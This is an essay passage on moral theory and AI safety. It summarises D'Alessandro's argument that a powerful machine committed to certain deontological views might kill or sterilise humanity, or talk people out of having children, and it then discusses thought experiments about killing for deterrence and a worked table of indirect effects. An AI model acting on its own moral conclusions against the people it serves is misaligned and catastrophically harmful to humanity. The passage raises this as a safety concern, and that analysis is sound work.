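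D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that moral rules don't guarantee safety. Deontology is the family of theories according to which some acts are wrong for reasons other than their consequences. Many of its defenders hold that harming people is much worse than benefiting them is good. If causing pain is permissible only when the benefits are far greater, and the pleasures of an ordinary life are not far greater than its pains, then having children is wrong.

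A powerful machine that accepted this could be very dangerous. If it expected people to use it to fill the galaxy with new human beings, it might kill or sterilise everyone now to stop itself from taking part in what it regards as a much greater harm. It might also persuade people to stop having children, which many versions of deontology would allow. Some deontologists deny that deaths add up at all, and one proposal is to toss a coin weighted by the number of people on each side. A machine using that method to choose between human extinction and the death of half the population would have a one in three chance of choosing extinction.

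Most people would take it as evidence against their theory if it led to extinction, but D'Alessandro worries that a machine might not. He also doubts that designers can simply add a ban on dangerous acts. A ban on any act with the slightest risk would stop the machine from doing anything, while a ban only on acts above some level of risk wouldn't help it choose between a thousand deaths and extinction when both are above that level. Barrington's rounding handles that choice because it keeps the difference in size, but D'Alessandro notes that no approach to risk has won wide acceptance.

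His argument does not support installing a plain harm-minimising rule instead. He points out that under standard consequentialism, one should act dangerously whenever doing so has the best expected results. A designer who adds "never kill" to such a rule still has to forecast what the machine will do to obey that prohibition.

### When indirect effects favour killing

Second-order effects can be reasons for a shocking act, although people usually mention them as reasons against one. For example, telishment, in which officials secretly convict an innocent man, is supposed to do good entirely by deterring others.

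Suppose the town isolates its patients, and the police shoot a healthy man and announce that he had been hiding an infection. If this frightens enough people into going to the hospital, reporting rises from 80% to 81%. R falls from 0.88 to 0.86, and expected deaths from the disease fall from 42 to 36, so killing one innocent man saves about six people. The killing would prevent as many deaths as it caused if it persuaded just one infected person in 700 to come forward. The effect of a small change in reporting, which counted heavily against shooting infected people, now favours shooting a healthy man.

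If the truth came out and reporting fell to 70%, about 7,400 people could die, so even a 1 in 500 chance of this would outweigh the benefit. But this objection depends on the risk of exposure. Anyone who thinks the killing would be wrong even if the police were certain to get away with it has to say that it is sometimes wrong to use a person's death to frighten others.

Sidgwick similarly noticed that people commonly think some rebellions are morally necessary, but also think governments should severely punish the leaders of failed ones to deter others from rebelling without good reason. A government may then execute a leader whose cause was just in order to prevent unjustified rebellions.

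Counting people's feelings can also favour a harmful policy. Williams imagines a small racial minority that does no harm, in a society where most people are so prejudiced that they hate knowing it is there. If the sum includes their discomfort, driving the minority out may minimise harm. Like Bentham's alarm, this discomfort hurts even if nobody changes what they do. A utilitarian could leave it out because it rests on a mistake, but he would then have to leave out the surgeon's guilt for the same reason. A rule-writer can't count the public's horror at a secret killing and then refuse to count its hatred of the infected just because she dislikes the result. She could consistently ignore both feelings and count only what people do because of a policy, but she would then also ignore fear, which can be a serious harm.

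Someone known to minimise harm also invites threats. In Williams's *Against Utilitarianism*, an abridgement of his essay, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers to discourage protests. The captain offers to free the rest if Jim, a foreign visitor, shoots one of them himself. If only the number of deaths matters, Jim should do it, and the villagers beg him to. Williams doubts that precedent matters here, because the situation is so unusual. But he argues more generally that an opponent who knows you will always do whatever is needed to prevent the worst outcome can get you to do terrible things by threatening worse ones. People who reliably refuse to go beyond a certain point may face fewer such threats, even though their refusal sometimes has very bad results.

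### Checks against choosing effects to fit

Indirect effects can support either side, so a rule-writer who has already decided what she wants can usually find some that favour her choice. She can make this harder by listing the effects on both sides, with a range for each, before adding them up. It helps if someone who disagrees with her writes the other side's list.

In an invented example, a city considers letting the police search homes for infected people who have not reported themselves. City officials write down their estimates before calculating a total.

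| Effect of the searches | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented by isolating the people they find | 12 | 12 |
| Deaths prevented because others report to avoid a search | 1 | 6 |
| Deaths during the searches | 1 | 1 |
| Deaths because frightened people avoid clinics | 2 | 20 |

At best, the searches save 12 + 6 − 1 − 2 = 15 lives, and at worst they cause 1 + 20 − 12 − 1 = 8 more deaths. An official could argue for the searches by mentioning only the people who report to avoid one, or against them by mentioning only the people who avoid clinics, and both effects would be real.

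The officials should then find how many deaths from avoiding clinics would change the verdict. The searches do more harm than good above 12 such deaths if they encourage few people to report, and above 17 if they encourage many. Both figures are within the estimated range of 2 to 20, so the estimates don't show whether the searches do more harm than good. Better evidence about clinic visits would help more than better evidence about anything else in the table. The city could try the searches in a few districts and compare clinic visits there with visits elsewhere.

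Writing down the figure of 12 to 17 in advance also makes it harder to change later. Suppose the trial suggests that 9 people would die from avoiding clinics. An opponent of the searches may then argue that the searches could also damage trust in the schools. She may be right, and the officials should consider it, but they should ask for the same quality of evidence as they would if a supporter suggested a new benefit. If they would have dismissed that benefit as speculation, they should either dismiss the harm to schools too or look for evidence about both.
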